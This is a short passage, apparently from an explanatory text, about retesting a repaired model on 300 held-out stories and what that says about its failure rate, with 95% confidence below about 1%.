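After retraining the model or redesigning those boxes, they could test the fragment again to see whether they had fixed the fault. To check for other faults, they would need stories not used in the repair. If the model answered all 300 such stories correctly, each with somebody other than Andrew in the park, they could be 95% confident that its failure rate on stories of that kind was below about 1%.
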